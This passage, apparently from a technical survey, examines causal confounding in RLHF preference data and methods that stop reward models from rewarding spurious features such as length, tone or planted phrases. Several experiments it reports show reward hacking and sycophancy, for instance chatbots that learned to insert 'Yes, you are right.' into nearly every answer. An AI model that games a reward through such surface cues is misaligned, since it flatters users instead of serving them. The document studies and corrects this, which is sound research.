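This would raise 13.7% to about 26%, a little above the observed figure. A weak penalty can therefore turn a very small advantage into a large change in behaviour. However, training may amplify any conspicuous phrase. Adding a greeting to a random seventh of the answers would be a useful control. The word "Monday" rose only from 9.1% to 11.8%.

The second dataset comes from Upworthy, a news site that ran A/B tests in which it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. Loghmani mimicked ordinary records by keeping only one headline from each test. Models trained on these single headlines had an AUC of 0.74 at picking the winners of other A/B tests, compared with 0.82 for models trained on the comparisons. Click rates varied from month to month, which may explain part of the gap, but the single-headline data also contained only about a quarter as many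 headlines.

Tuning the models' regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, gave a better sign of confounding. A strength of 18,000 gave the best predictions for held-out single headlines, while 50,000 was best for the A/B tests. Held-out records have the same monthly patterns as the training records, so a model that learns those patterns scores better on them than it should.

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum:

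y = g(text and other features) + h(C) + noise

Here C is a recorded confounder, such as the month or a price. The method estimates h, subtracts it from each outcome, and trains the reward model on what is left. For example, Airbnb listings described as "affordable" may get more bookings because they are cheap. Subtracting the effect of price should stop the reward model from attributing those extra bookings to the word, but only if the dataset includes the price.

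Loghmani tested this on sports headlines with invented outcomes, where s is the headline's sentiment, p is the topic's popularity, and

y = s + 0.1p + noise

In one scenario, popularity depended only on the region of the team in the headline. In the other, it also fell by 10.5 for every unit of sentiment, as if sad news drew crowds. Substituting this into the formula gives

y = s + 0.1 × (region − 10.5s) + noise = −0.05s + 0.1 × region + noise

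Positive headlines therefore did slightly worse in the records, although sentiment was supposed to be the measure of quality. Loghmani trained reward models on these outcomes and used them to train a headline writer, whose headlines had an average sentiment of 0.476 beforehand. Afterwards the averages were:

| What the reward model learned from | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity tied to sentiment |
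|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Recorded outcome | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Recorded outcome, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| Recorded outcome minus popularity's estimated effect (DeconfoundLM) | 0.842 | 0.850 |

In the first scenario, the correction also reduced the number of headlines that mentioned East Coast teams, the most popular teams, from about 1,190 to 531 out of 3,000.

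These results depend on a causal assumption that can't be confirmed from the recorded outcomes. In the second scenario's equations, sentiment changes popularity. If cheerful headlines put readers off a topic, popularity is a mediator, the total effect of sentiment is −0.05, and the uncorrected reward model is right. Subtracting popularity makes sense only if sad events cause both negative headlines and larger audiences, which is Loghmani's interpretation. The recorded outcomes would be the same in both cases. Loghmani acknowledges a similar doubt about Upworthy, where monthly changes in clicks may partly reflect changes of editors, who can make headlines better or worse.

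Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead apply the back-door formula to DPO in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They explicitly assume that the data record every confounder. For Reddit votes, their confounder is the subreddit, the community where a post appears. This is an odd choice, because both answers in a pair reply to the same post and so come from the same subreddit. The formula also requires knowing how AskAnthropology's members would vote on answers from AskAcademia, and the data contain no such votes.

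A further problem is that their algorithm inserts various subreddits' names into the prompt but keeps the original winner each time, so it also counts a vote by academics as a vote by anthropologists. Averaging over the names can't show how the other communities would have voted.

### Correcting for people who don't respond

Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its small talk. They copy half of the factual answers they like, a tenth of the small talk they like, and nothing they dislike. The copy rates are then 30% and 6%, and a reward model that counts every uncopied response as disliked will score the factual answers much higher, although users like both equally often.

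Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, reweight feedback by the probability that a user gives any. Let T_i be 1 if the user rated response i and 0 if not, and let p_i be the probability of a rating given the prompt and response, called the propensity. If ℓ_i is the reward model's usual loss on that rating, the standard weighted loss over all N responses is

(1/N) Σ (T_i / p_i) ℓ_i

If users rate one in ten responses of a certain kind, each of those ratings counts ten times, so that it also represents the nine unrated responses.

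The formula is unbiased if every propensity is correct and above zero, and if, among users who see the same prompt and response, the decision to rate is unrelated to the rating they would give. That last condition often fails. Suppose half of all users like a response. Users who like it rate it 20% of the time, and the others rate it 5% of the time. Then 80% of its ratings are positive. The overall propensity is 12.5%, so every rating gets a weight of 8, and 80% of the weighted ratings are still positive. The hidden cause here is each user's opinion, and no weight based only on the text can correct for it.

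Copying is harder still to interpret, because there is no action that means "I dislike this". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write a copy as

Y = Y* × T

where Y* is 1 if the user likes the response and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on such a liking. Their method estimates both probabilities and uses them to guess which silent users were satisfied. They prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these guesses match the true probabilities.

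Copy data alone can't separate the probability that a user likes a response from the probability that a user who likes it will copy it. A copy rate of 12% could mean that 60% of users like the response and 20% of those copy it, or that 20% like it and 60% of those copy it. Telling these cases apart requires something more, such as a survey of users who didn't copy or an assumption about how each probability varies with the text. The researchers tested their method on datasets with known ratings, from which they simulated the copying. They could therefore check its results against those ratings, which a developer with only real logs can't do.

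### Assigning texts and models at random

Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that a developer should look for text that causes good outcomes and not merely text that accompanies them. They remove the effect of readers' choices by using crowdsourced data, in which chance decides who reads what. To estimate how well a new language model f would do, they reweight the outcomes:

V(f) = average of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] × y

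P_f(x) is the probability that the new model writes text x, and P_R(x) is the probability that the experiment showed it. The experiment must have some chance of showing any text that the new model might write.

Randomised data are usually scarce, so a second version of the method adds a model ĝ that predicts outcomes and can learn from confounded records:

V(f) = average of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] × (y − ĝ(x)) + average of ĝ over the new model's texts

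The first term uses the experiment to measure ĝ's errors and cancel them. The estimate is unbiased if either the experiment's probabilities or ĝ is correct, a property called double robustness. As an extreme test, Lin and colleagues trained ĝ on data with every outcome negated. Their method still worked, but one that relied on ĝ alone did not. They concede that the method needs a record of every confounder if the data isn't randomised.

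A developer can also randomise which model answers. In ordinary logs, users often pick the model themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) assumes that a hidden state of the user affects both this choice and the rating. For example, someone who likes concise prose may choose a concise model and then rate it highly. The paper proves that a small experiment with random model choice, combined with a simulator that reruns each model on stored prompts, is enough to identify how users would rate each model on average. The experiment shows how people rate a given text, and the simulator shows how often each model writes it. Adding the large confounded log can make the estimates more precise, but identification doesn't require it.

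The proof requires the model to affect the rating only through the text it writes. This assumption is reasonable for whole texts, but it isn't enough to find the effect of a single feature such as length.

### Why a random model is a poor instrument for length

An instrumental variable changes the cause under study, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no cause with the outcome. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a naive analyst may conclude that high prices attract buyers. Fuel costs change prices without changing people's wish to travel, so the analyst can estimate the effect of price from the sales that follow a change in fuel costs, without recording the holidays or any other cause of demand.

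With a yes-or-no instrument Z, the estimated effect is

(change in outcome when Z changes) / (change in feature when Z changes)

Now take the careful and careless models from the toy example and assign one to each user at random. From the two models' approval rates and shares of long responses, the estimated effect of length is

(74 − 50) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 40 points

The true effect is zero, and a naive comparison of long and short responses gives only 14.4 points. The instrument does worse because the careful model also writes more correct responses, so the choice of model affects approval through correctness. Randomising that choice doesn't remove this effect. Assigning many different models would let an analyst estimate the effects of several features together, but only if the analyst lists every feature that matters and the models differ in enough independent ways.

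Fokoué suggests using random response templates, which change the format but not the content, as an instrument for the effect of quality. But an instrument for quality has to change quality without changing surface features, and these templates do the reverse. They could instead serve as an instrument for format. A random word limit could similarly serve as an instrument for length, if the shorter answers lost only padding. For upvotes, a site could shuffle the order of answers as an instrument for views, if readers don't take a high position as a sign of quality.

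### Two indicators of a hidden cause

Proximal inference, which Shao calls proximal causal learning, uses two imperfect indicators of a hidden cause when the cause itself was not recorded. If the hidden cause is a user's engagement, one indicator, Z, could be the time the user spent writing the prompt. The other, W, could be their rating of an earlier, unrelated response. Z must not affect approval except through engagement or the feature under study. W must not depend on that feature, and the errors in the two indicators must be unrelated.

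In a linear model the method has two steps:

1. Predict W from Z and the feature.
2. Regress approval on the feature and this prediction.

Adjusting for W directly would leave some confounding, because W is noisy. The prediction contains only the part of W that Z and the feature explain, so it reflects engagement and not W's errors.

Fokoué's simulation is a good setting for comparing these approaches. In it, hidden engagement U drives both quality C and length L, but preference Y depends only on C. Fokoué's correction treats L, Y and Ĉ, a noisy measure of quality, as observed and does not use U. It removes from Ĉ and Y whatever L predicts, then regresses one remainder on the other.

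The remainders are uncorrelated with length by construction, so length gets no weight, whatever its true effect. By a standard result for linear models, the weight on Ĉ is the same as in the original regression. The correction therefore amounts to deleting the length term from the original fitted model.

To illustrate with invented figures, let C and L each equal U plus independent noise, let Ĉ equal C plus noise, and let U and every noise term have variance 1. The estimates below compare this case with one in which each unit of length really adds 1 to preference.

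| Method | Weight on quality (true value 2) | Weight on length when its true effect is 0 | Weight on length when its true effect is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Fokoué's correction | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression that includes engagement | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proximal inference | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

Fokoué's correction gives the same reward model in both cases, so it can't detect whether length is a spurious proxy. It doesn't need a record of engagement, but it does need the other variables, because it removes length and rewards Ĉ.

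For the last row, Ĉ serves as W because it reflects engagement and doesn't depend on length. The analyst needs only one more indicator. Here that is writing time, set equal to U plus its own noise. The method then recovers the right weights without any record of engagement.

It works only if writing time has no effect of its own on approval. If people rate an answer more generously because they worked hard on the prompt, and each unit of writing time therefore adds 0.2 to approval, the estimated weight on length falls by 0.2. Length would then appear to lower approval even though it is harmless, and no one could detect the mistake from these four recorded variables.

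## Using disagreement between annotators to recover hidden features

Proximal inference relies on recorded indicators of the hidden cause, such as writing time. Some preference datasets have no such indicators but record which annotator made each choice. If every annotator cares about correctness but only some care about bullet points, the preference for bullet points looks more like personal taste than a judgment of quality.

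*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum et al., 2025) proves that, under strong assumptions, differences between annotators can be used to separate the features that every annotator uses from the rest, without anyone naming or measuring the features beforehand. It also proves a theorem for data that include a stand-in for the unwanted feature.

### Recovery up to an invertible transformation

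Let T denote a prompt and its response, and let Z denote the features behind the text, such as correctness, clarity and tone. The analyst sees T but not Z. A neural network can summarise T as a list of numbers, but many different lists usually fit the data equally well, and nothing guarantees that any one number measures clarity.

Ng and colleagues therefore try to recover a group of features as a block. Suppose the genuine features are correctness and clarity, and the network learns

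u = correctness + clarity

v = correctness − clarity

No information is lost, since correctness is (u + v)/2 and clarity is (u − v)/2. If the true reward is 2 × correctness + clarity, a reward model can calculate it as 1.5u + 0.5v. The network has recovered the two features up to an invertible transformation, so someone could convert its numbers back into the originals. An analyst looking at u and v still wouldn't know what either one meant. The method guarantees only that the block contains everything about correctness and clarity and nothing about other features, such as length.

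### When the data include a stand-in

The stand-in, S, could be a response's word count or the presence of a certain phrase. The theorem assumes that the text T equals g(Z) for some invertible function g, so the text fully determines its features Z. It divides these features into Z_S, which depend statistically on S, and Z_C, which are independent of S. Ng and colleagues call Z_C bias-free.

Their main assumption is that S has a rich enough influence on Z_S. Take any event A that is defined by the features and depends at least partly on Z_S. Its probability must change with S:

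P(Z ∈ A | S = s₁) ≠ P(Z ∈ A | S = s₂) for some values s₁ and s₂

A network that fits the data with a block independent of S then recovers Z_C up to an invertible transformation. If the learned block depended on Z_S, some event defined by the block would also depend on Z_S, so the event's probability would change with S. This would contradict the block's independence from S.

With continuous features, two values of S can never satisfy this assumption, although Ng and colleagues write that two are enough. Some combinations of features are more likely under s₁ and others under s₂. If we combine a small region of each kind so that the differences in probability cancel, we get an event that depends on Z_S but has the same probability under both values, which violates the assumption. The theorem might still hold under a weaker assumption that covers only events a realistic network could produce.

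Confounded data raise a more basic problem. In the dataset from the careful and careless models, long responses are more often correct. If S is length, correctness therefore depends on S and belongs to Z_S, so the theorem would guarantee a representation without correctness. The theorem protects a genuine feature only when that feature is independent of S, and a hidden common cause makes the two dependent.

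### When the data show only who gave each rating

The other theorem needs no stand-in. It assumes that annotator k's reward for a response is

R_k = W⁽ᵏ⁾ Z_{A_k} + ε_k

where A_k is the set of features that the annotator uses, W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights on them, and ε_k is independent noise. Rewards are therefore linear in the features. The theorem also treats each R_k as observed, although most preference datasets record only choices. With n features in total, it makes four more assumptions:

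| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The distribution of an annotator's rewards determines its parameters η | KL(p(R_k; η) ‖ p(R_k; η′)) = 0 implies η = η′ |
| Responses vary in every direction | There are n linearly independent feature vectors Z⁽¹⁾, …, Z⁽ⁿ⁾ |
| Annotators' weights vary in every direction | There are n linearly independent weight vectors W⁽¹⁾, …, W⁽ⁿ⁾ |
| Among annotators who use the same set A, the weights obey no fixed linear relation | P(W_A v = 0 given A) = 0 for every nonzero v |

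The features that all annotators share, ∩ₖ Z_{A_k}, are then recoverable up to an invertible transformation.

The paper illustrates this with two annotators and five unnamed features. One annotator relies on features 1 to 4 and the other on features 3 to 5. With invented names for the features, the example looks like this:

| Feature | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bullet points | Uses | Ignores |
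| 2. Confident tone | Uses | Ignores |
| 3. Correctness | Uses | Uses |
| 4. Clarity | Uses | Uses |
| 5. Length | Ignores | Uses |

The shared features are 3 and 4. Two people can't satisfy the assumptions, because five features require five linearly independent weight vectors. The example works if each column describes a type of annotator and each type includes many people who weigh their features differently.

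The proof depends on sparsity. It considers a learner that explains the ratings with no more features per annotator, and no more shared features, than there really are. Suppose the learner replaced correctness with q = correctness + length. Annotators of the first type ignore length, so the learner would have to write correctness as q − length and would need five features to explain their ratings instead of four. The limit rules this out. Mixing correctness with clarity adds no features, because everyone uses both, so the theorem can recover them only as a block. (In practice, a developer wouldn't know the true numbers of features and would have to estimate them.)

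Ng and colleagues need two further conditions to conclude that the shared features are the genuine ones. Every annotator must use every genuine feature, and no spurious feature may be used by every annotator.

### A bias that everyone shares

Now suppose annotators of the second type also like a confident tone. They use features 2 to 5, so the shared features become 2, 3 and 4, and the learned block includes tone. The ratings would be the same if a confident tone actually made responses better, so no number of ratings can expose the bias. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

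Annotators could realistically share biases. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, and a shared tight deadline could lead all the annotators to take the same shortcuts.

The method can also discard real values. Suppose feature 5 is whether a response works well with a screen reader, rather than length, and only annotators of the second type consider it. The theorem then excludes it from the shared block, just as it excludes bullet points. A single annotator who ignores clarity would likewise remove clarity from the block. If each annotator independently has a 5% chance of ignoring a particular genuine feature, the chance that all 50 annotators use it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Recruiting more varied annotators therefore removes more real values along with more biases.

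Not every disagreement helps, because the theorem needs some annotators to give a spurious feature a weight of exactly zero. Movva and colleagues found that some of Community Alignment's annotators prefer lists and others prefer paragraphs. Formatting affects both groups' choices, so it would count as a shared feature even though their preferences are opposite.

### What the experiments tested

All of Ng and colleagues' experiments use a recorded stand-in, so none tests the theorem about annotators. Their method first trains a network to compress each text into two blocks of numbers, one of them bias-free, and to reconstruct the text from both. The training penalizes any dependence between the bias-free block and S. The method then trains a reward model on the bias-free block alone.

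On simulated data with known features, the learned block and the true block predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. S had two values, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still did fairly well.

Two further experiments used text. In one, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." mostly before correct answers in the training data and then weakened that link in the test data. In the other, the reward model had to prefer the right label, "positive" or "negative", for shoe reviews. All the positive reviews in training mentioned colour and all the negative ones mentioned size, and the test sets varied this link until it was fully reversed. The comparison included a penalty method from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which the next part describes. The lowest accuracy across the test sets was:

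| Reward model | Inserted phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the bias-free block | 63% | 60% |
| Trained with the penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The gains are large, but separating the blocks explains only part of them. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on both blocks had a worst-case accuracy of 55%, and one trained on the spurious block alone had 53%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model's 31% therefore came from something else in the method, perhaps the compression. A measure of how much the model relies on the concepts gives better evidence that the separation helps. It was 0.15 with the bias-free block and 0.42 with both.

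The shoe reviews also show why independence from a stand-in isn't enough. Suppose a reward model prefers "positive" whenever a review mentions colour and "negative" whenever it mentions size. Each review appears once with each label, so half the texts about colour get a high score, and so do half the texts about size. The scores are therefore independent of the concept, even though the model relies only on the concept. The model would prefer the correct label for every training review, but the wrong one for every review if the link between concept and sentiment were reversed.

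The inserted phrase creates the opposite difficulty. If the two kinds of prompt in that experiment were equally common, 80% of the training responses with the phrase were correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness would then be correlated with the phrase, so a representation independent of the phrase would have to lose some information about correctness.

### Penalising features that someone has named

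Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that the score would stay the same if only the unwanted feature changed:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

Reber and colleagues tested for this by rewriting responses. Wang and colleagues consider such rewrites too hard to produce for training and use a statistical substitute. They sort responses into bins, for example by length, and penalise differences between the bins' scores:

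Loss = usual loss + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far two distributions differ. Someone has to name the feature before the responses can go into bins.

In their main test of sycophancy, Wang and colleagues tied the phrase "Yes, you are right." to correct answers and trained a chatbot with the resulting reward model. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and a version that compared chosen and rejected responses separately reduced it to 19.8%. On film reviews, that second version reduced reliance on irrelevant concepts, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 59%.

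Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal scores across bins are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. The colour-and-size model meets the condition without being invariant, which may be why the penalty helped so little on the shoe reviews. If a hidden common cause links length to quality, the condition isn't even necessary. In the toy dataset, a reward model that gives 1.39 points for correctness and nothing for length is invariant to length, but its average score is about 0.33 points higher for long responses because more of them are correct. Training could equalise the averages by deducting that amount for length, but the reward model would then penalise harmless padding.

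Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise several named features at once. Their method is called PRISM but has no connection with the dataset of that name. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o scores qualities such as sycophancy. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(lead − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ_j corr(r, Φ_j)²

where Φ_j is the score for feature j and K, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two responses are on these features. The first term gives slightly more influence to pairs that the named features can't tell apart. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the increase is at most about 10%. The second term penalises correlation between the reward and each feature.

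PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, and its overall accuracy was 71.0%, slightly above the best alternative's 70.1%. But it was right on only 46.9% of the hard questions, which is worse than guessing.

Ye and colleagues concede that their method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance. Choosing those shortcuts can be awkward. Their list includes creativity and helpfulness, and penalising a reward model for matching a measure of helpfulness makes sense only if that measure is badly flawed.

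### Splitting the representation without naming a feature

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a method, CausalRM, that needs no list. It is unrelated to the method of the same name that reweights user feedback. The network divides its summary of a response into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512, and only the causal part affects the reward. As in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model, the network is trained against a second network, which here tries to predict annotators' choices from the non-causal part. Other loss terms limit how much information each part carries and require the two together to reconstruct the original summary.

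This design does not distinguish a spurious predictor of approval from a genuine one. If length helps predict annotators' choices, the second network can use any trace of length in the non-causal part, so training pushes length out of that part even though it is supposed to be there. The limits on information may still help by removing cues that add little to the prediction.

Factored CausalRM works well in the reported tests. Researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training, then added it to both kinds equally often in the test data. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 1.7 points with factored CausalRM and by 11.4 with an ordinary reward model. Factored CausalRM also beat the penalty of Wang and colleagues, 70.6% to 67.1%, although the penalty was set up to ignore that specific phrase. Removing the second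 network lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while removing both limits on information lowered it by 24.6. The limits therefore seem to matter more than the attempt to separate causes.

Another test changed only the final answer in solutions to maths problems. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered factored CausalRM's score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that factored CausalRM responds to an important feature, the correctness of the answer, whatever the reason for the improvement.

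The paper also proves that the causal part is identifiable. The theorem assumes data from several environments in which the spurious features vary and the relationship between genuine features and reward stays fixed, and it assumes that the learned causal part is independent of the environment. The training procedure uses no environment labels and has no term to enforce that independence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the procedure recovers the causal part.

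### Removing a feature without detecting a confounder

None of these methods detects a hidden confounder. Each assumes a structure in which unwanted features can be removed:

| Method | Must someone name the unwanted feature? | What the method takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-free block with a stand-in | Yes | Genuine features are independent of the stand-in |
| Features shared by all annotators | No, but the data must identify annotators | Everyone uses every genuine feature, and no bias is universal |
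| Counterfactual invariance | Yes | Genuine features are independent of the named feature |
| PRISM | Yes | The listed features don't deserve reward |
| Factored CausalRM | No | Genuine and spurious features can be separated |

A test for confounding must be able to show that there is none. Factored CausalRM is not such a test, because it divides its representation in two even when the data contain no confounding. The penalties reduce the influence of length regardless of why length is linked with approval. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that "true" causality here "represents the user's belief about what is true."

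The theorem about annotators comes closest to providing a way to discover hidden features, but it separates out individual taste. In the toy dataset, length influences no annotator, so it appears in nobody's set of features. A cause outside the text, such as a user's expertise, isn't among the features. If such a cause affects both the ratings and the responses people see, it violates the assumption of independent noise.

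This theorem at least allows for a negative result, because the set of unshared features is empty when all annotators use the same features. But the set would also be empty if they all had the same bias.

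## Testing whether annotators' working conditions are a shared hidden cause

Ng and colleagues' method needs annotators to disagree, so it can't find a bias they all share. Annotators' working conditions could produce such a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stressful work changes what annotators prefer. They call an annotator's mood, attention and emotional control at the time of judging the *rater state*. Many annotators work for the same few vendors, under the same schedules and rules, so stress could push their choices in the same direction.

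This is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analysed no preference data. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and it's unclear how often the same people compare chatbot responses. Comparing responses could itself be distressing when the prompts involve abuse or self-harm.

### A shift that more labels can't remove

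An annotator in state s prefers response y to y′ with probability

p_s = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

A dataset mixes labels from different states, so the reward model learns from the average of these probabilities. Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain changes the probability from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The average is then

(1 − f) p₀ + f (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

For example, rested annotators might choose equally often between a response that validates the user's feelings and one that gives practical advice. If strain adds 15 percentage points to the validating response's chances and affects a fifth of the labels, that response wins 53% of the time. Collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to 53%, not 50%:

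| Labels, one per annotator | Shift caused by strain | Standard error if errors are independent | Standard error if annotators at five workplaces share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 points | 1.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 0.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 100,000 | 3 points | 0.2 points | 7.1 points |

The last column assumes a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between annotators at the same workplace. By a standard formula for clustered data, N annotators in groups of n are worth only

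N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A thousand annotators in five groups of 200 are worth about 48, and hiring more people at the same five workplaces can never raise this above 50. (Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF annotators.) Hiring at many more workplaces would help with these correlated errors, but it would not remove the 3-point shift if the new workplaces were just as stressful.

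Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 3-point shift corresponds to 0.12 points of reward. With Loghmani's weak penalty of τ = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the validating response by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Testing the reward model on held-out labels wouldn't expose the problem if strained annotators supplied those labels too.

### Five predictions and an audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained annotators to favour responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. They make five predictions:

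1. An annotator's preference for validating responses rises with their total exposure to distressing content.
2. Affected models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral prompts.
3. Models trained with different annotators under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When users are distressed, affected models offer much more validation relative to advice than models trained under standard conditions.
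5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a user mentioning suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction is about annotators, and testing it requires companies' private records. The others are about finished models and could come true for reasons other than annotators' working conditions, such as a company wanting its chatbot to sound warm.

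A direct test would need several kinds of record:

| Record | What it could show | Is it usually available? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each judgement | Session length, breaks and drift during a session | Often |
| Annotator's identity | Whether one person's choices change, and whether colleagues' choices change together | Not reliably |
| Task history | Earlier exposure to distressing material | Often missing |

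If task histories are unavailable, an analyst could instead use the share of sensitive prompts in an annotator's recent work. They would also need to know when instructions, models or vendor policies changed, since any of these could alter annotators' choices. If choices stay stable over time after accounting for these changes and for prompt topic, working conditions become a less plausible shared cause.

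The audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe in detail examines models, not annotators. It collects at least five responses to each of 200 prompts and measures features such as how soon validation appears. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of one model, Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o, another AI model, rated the new comparisons used in the preference-training stage, so the pilot can't test whether strain affected those ratings. GPT-4o might pass on a bias learned from its own annotators, but the pilot couldn't identify the source of that bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot would test their measurements, not the cause.

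### When strain is a confounder

Suppose half the annotators are strained and choose the validating response 70% of the time, while the rest choose it 50% of the time. If pairs go to annotators at random, the validating response wins 60% of comparisons. That rate reflects the true average effect of validation on these annotators' choices. Strain isn't a confounder here, though it has changed what the strained annotators approve of, which may make approval a worse measure of quality.

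Now suppose strained annotators judge 80% of the pairs in which one response is more validating, because those pairs come from the same queue of distressing conversations that strained them. The validating response then wins 66% of the time. The extra 6 points come from confounding, since the queue affects both the annotators' state and the responses they see. Assigning pairs at random would remove these 6 points but not the effect of strain itself.

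An annotator's state can confound the data only if it is linked to which responses the annotator sees or which judgements enter the dataset. For example, strained annotators could skip certain pairs, so their judgements on those pairs would be missing.

### What a pattern of independences can reveal

The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm looks for hidden common causes in data from a single source. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that are independent, either overall or after holding other variables fixed. Finally, it uses the pattern of independences to determine which way the remaining connections can point. A two-headed arrow means that a hidden cause affects both variables and neither affects the other, as *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains.

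The careful and careless models from the toy example can produce this pattern if the developer adds a random word limit that removes only padding. The limit changes length but not approval, so it is independent of approval. Among long responses, the two are related, because a response that is long despite a tight limit probably came from the careful model and is therefore more likely to be correct. FCI uses these two facts to rule out length as a cause of approval. Approval comes after the response is written, so it can't cause length either, which leaves a hidden common cause.

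Other situations are harder to tell apart:

| Situation | Are the limit and approval independent? | Are they independent among responses of the same length? |
|---|---|---|
| Length and approval only share a hidden cause | Yes | No |
| Length affects approval and there is no hidden cause | No | Yes |
| Length affects approval and they share a hidden cause | No | No |
| Length affects approval, and the limit also removes useful content | No | No |

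The last two rows are identical, so FCI can't determine whether a hidden cause exists. It marks each uncertain end of a connection with a circle, which *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) describes as ambiguity between an arrowhead and a tail. If only length and approval were recorded, both ends of their connection would be ambiguous.

According to *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011), FCI is correct with any number of hidden variables, but only if it has the right independences and no effects happen to cancel out. Tests on real data sometimes get the independences wrong. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) reports that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which can reduce accuracy in small samples. This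 is a serious concern for text, which has many features.

### Comparing batches of annotators

Data collected under several sets of conditions can reveal more than data collected under one. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) develops a test that we can apply to hypothetical batches of annotators who rate single responses.

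Suppose tired night-shift annotators approve 70% of responses and day-shift annotators approve 50%, whatever the text says. The developer happens to test a warmer model at night, so 80% of night-time responses are warm, compared with 20% during the day. If each shift supplies half the ratings, annotators approve 66% of warm responses and 54% of plain ones, although warmth has no effect. (In a pairwise comparison, this general leniency would cancel out, because the same annotator judges both responses.)

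The dataset records each rating's batch but not its shift. The night shift produces 75% of the ratings in half the batches and 25% in the other half.

Let T_i be the warmth of response i, Y_i its approval, and X_i any recorded common causes, such as the topic. Response j is another response from the same batch. Without a hidden confounder, and under assumptions discussed below,

T_j ⊥ Y_i | T_i, X_i, X_j

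where ⊥ means "is independent of". In other words, once we know the warmth of response i and both topics, the warmth of response j should not help us predict whether response i was approved.

The hidden shift breaks this independence. If response j is warm, the batch probably has more night work, so a night-shift annotator is more likely to have rated response i:

| | If response j is warm | If response j is plain |
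|---|---|---|
| Approval of a warm response i | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| Approval of a plain response i | 55.1% | 53.1% |

The columns would match if the shift affected only warmth or only approval. They would also match if every batch had the same share of night work and the same method of assigning responses, because response j would then give no information about its batch. The test therefore works only if conditions change between batches.

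A developer could carry it out as follows:

1. Define the batches, for example as one vendor's work in one week.
2. Check that the share of warm responses varies between batches, even for the same topics.
3. Draw two ratings by different annotators from each batch, and call them i and j.
4. Test across all the batches whether the warmth of j predicts the approval of i, given the warmth of i and both topics.
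5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with unused ratings and combine the results.

The number of batches matters a great deal. Here confounding creates a 12-point difference in approval, but the test has to detect a difference of only 1.9 points. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 20,000 independent pairs. Karlsson and Krijthe got more encouraging results in simulations based on records of American twin births, with 51 places of birth as environments and simulated treatments and outcomes. The test usually detected hidden confounding when the resulting bias was large, but it became less sensitive as they adjusted for more recorded variables.

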